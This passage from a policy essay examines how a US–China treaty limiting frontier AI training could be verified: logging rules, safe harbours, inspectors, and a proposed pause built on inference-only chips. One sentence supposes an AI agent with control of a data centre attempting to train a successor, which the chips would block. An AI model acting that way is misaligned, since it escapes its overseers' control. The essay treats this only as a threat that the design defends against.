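A minimum size would spare universities and small firms most of the paperwork. Owners below it might only have to declare their chips, while larger ones would also have to log how they used them. This relies on inspectors noticing when small owners work together. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that as a given level of capability requires ever smaller facilities, inspectors could still prevent violations at known sites, but detecting hidden sites becomes intractable. A minimum size that is safe when the treaty starts may therefore become too high later, and lowering it would help only with the sites inspectors know about.

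A safe harbour would protect developers that keep approved logs and still lose some. Since 2018, Ohio has similarly given companies sued over data breaches a legal defence if they followed a recognised security standard. For training limits, the condition could be keeping two separate copies of the logs, one of them outside the developer's control. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, 500 developers with single copies would lose about five logs a year. With two independent copies each, one of them would lose both copies about once every 20 years on average. A bug in software that both copies use could make such losses much more common.

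Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data that passes through the models on the hypothetical cluster would cost only about $9,000 a year. But a cheater can exploit any data loss that inspectors routinely forgive. If the safe harbour excused gaps of up to 350,000 chip-hours, two of them would be enough to hide a forbidden run. The safe harbour should therefore excuse a developer only once and then require closer monitoring.

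Trusted intermediaries could see confidential records and tell inspectors only what they need to know. Companies already rely on independent auditors' reports about their cloud providers instead of inspecting the data centres themselves. AI developers have also started to let outsiders in. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic, the company he heads, has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. Under his proposal, evaluators could see offices, systems and internal risk assessments and publish their findings independently, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

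Those restrictions might cover the customers whose workloads are in doubt. Evaluators chosen by an American company would also do little to reassure China. AI Frontiers proposes giving inspectors from both countries read-only access to staff communications, work logs, code and data on chip use, through monitoring systems that the companies already run. This would require much less new equipment, but inspectors would miss anything those systems fail to record.

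Developers and governments could do work that no intermediary may see on dedicated clusters that are too small or too poorly connected for a large run. A classified cluster of 100 H100s would need more than nine months to reach the limit. Ten such clusters working together could reach it in a month, so the treaty would have to cap each government's total. A government that wants 100,000 chips for secret work won't accept this, and logging systems can't solve that political problem.

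Dedicated clusters for private customers are technically simpler but waste capacity. Suppose these customers use 12 per cent of the hypothetical cluster on average and 20 per cent at busy times. The developer has to reserve 1,000 chips for them, of which 400 stand idle on average. This idle time is worth about $7 million a year, or 8 per cent of the value of the cluster's chip time.

### A pause built into the chips

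The October 2026 proposal would make most of this record-keeping unnecessary. More than two dozen researchers from American, British and Canadian institutions published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired" pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both of the University of California, Berkeley, explained it in an interview with Nautilus. It would work roughly like this:

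1. The United States and China agree to stop training frontier models for about ten years, provided that each can verify that the other has stopped.
2. Chip factories stop making training-capable chips and make inference-only chips instead. These restrict the operations that training requires, and manufacturers could also limit them to approved models.
3. Governments locate and register the existing training-capable chips, and inspectors check that nobody trains on them.
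4. Owners gradually retire the old chips, so nobody can use them to restart the race.

The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them, and it buys the machines' mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. A Mint article by three of the paper's authors describes the machines as so large that each travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. A country would struggle to copy this supply chain in secret.

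Once the old chips are gone, a data centre could show that it had trained nothing by showing which chips it contained. Customers could keep their prompts private, and universities would need no logs. An AI agent with full control of the building still couldn't train a successor there. Governments might even run classified inference, as long as inspectors could check the chips going in.

For research that needs training, the authors suggest "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where scientists could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. Inspectors would still face the problem of small experiments, but in far fewer places. Inference-only chips could also generate text for reinforcement learning elsewhere, so some uses of them could still contribute to training during the pause.

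### Can a chip be good at inference and bad at training?

A chip with one model fixed in its circuits already exists. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, from the Toronto company Taalas, which permanently stores the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, but no independent tests had appeared when the article came out. The chip can also load adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust the model's behaviour. Somebody could train these on other chips, so the model's behaviour can still be changed after the HC1 is made.

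The HC1 holds a model with 8 billion parameters, so at the same density a trillion-parameter model would need 125 chips. Companies have had little reason to buy such hardware, because a better model may appear within months. The Mint article argues that a pause would change this, since the approved models would stay current for years.

More flexible inference chips are harder to separate from training chips. When a model receives a prompt, it processes the whole text at once, which requires a lot of parallel arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast the chip can read its memory. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* reports that hardware companies now often use different chips for these two steps, and that chips built for heavy computation, often ordinary GPUs, still process the prompts. Training uses much of the same arithmetic as prompt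 processing. A chip that handles prompts for many different models would therefore need a lock against training, and a determined state might break it. Chips with fixed parameters are safer, but buyers would have to replace the chip to get a new model.

A mistake in an approved model would also be hard to fix. If attackers found a serious weakness, an adapter might help, but otherwise owners would have to replace the hardware.

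### What the pause would still have to prove

Inspectors would no longer have to follow every chip's workload, but they would still have to find nearly every old chip. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, David Krueger (2026) says he and his co-authors found that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. Fithian reasons that expensive equipment leaves records when companies make it, sell it and deduct it from their taxes.

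Smuggling cases support only part of this. According to *5G CATS* (2026), American investigators used shipping and payment records to reconstruct the routes of chips allegedly diverted to China, but they did so months or years afterwards. One indictment alleges that the owner of a California server business used false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore. The paper also cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. That sum would buy about 32,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give. Records may eventually lead investigators to most of these chips, but a census has to find them before somebody uses them.

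Whether finding 99.9 per cent of chips is enough depends on the training limit. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors missed 20,000, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 35 hours. Fithian is concerned with much larger runs. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. The same run would take at least 20 to 30 months on 20,000 similar chips. The proposal is therefore far better suited to stopping progress beyond today's frontier than to enforcing a low training limit.

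That margin would shrink as training methods improved. If the computing needed for a given model halved every year, a run that now needs 100,000 chips would need about 3,100 after five years and 100 after ten. A pause would probably slow such improvements, but the Mint article accepts that more efficient training could make cheating easier to hide, and makes the length of the pause depend on this. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) warns that computing capacity also keeps growing during a pause, so a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. Inference-only chips largely remove the second problem, because the new capacity would be of little use for training.

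The authors also acknowledge that governments may lose patience, that inspectors would have to monitor chip factories strictly, and that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

Amodei doesn't discuss this pause, but he rejects pauses in general as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that developers can build it safely. The hardwired pause is meant to address the concern about authoritarian states by binding China too. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, doubts that this is possible yet. He said in Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that there is no technology today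 for confidently verifying that China has stopped.

Fithian agrees that the verification tools need more time, but expects them to be adequate because a training run large enough to advance the frontier is so hard to hide. The tools would be most needed in the first years of the pause, when almost all the world's AI chips could still be used for training.
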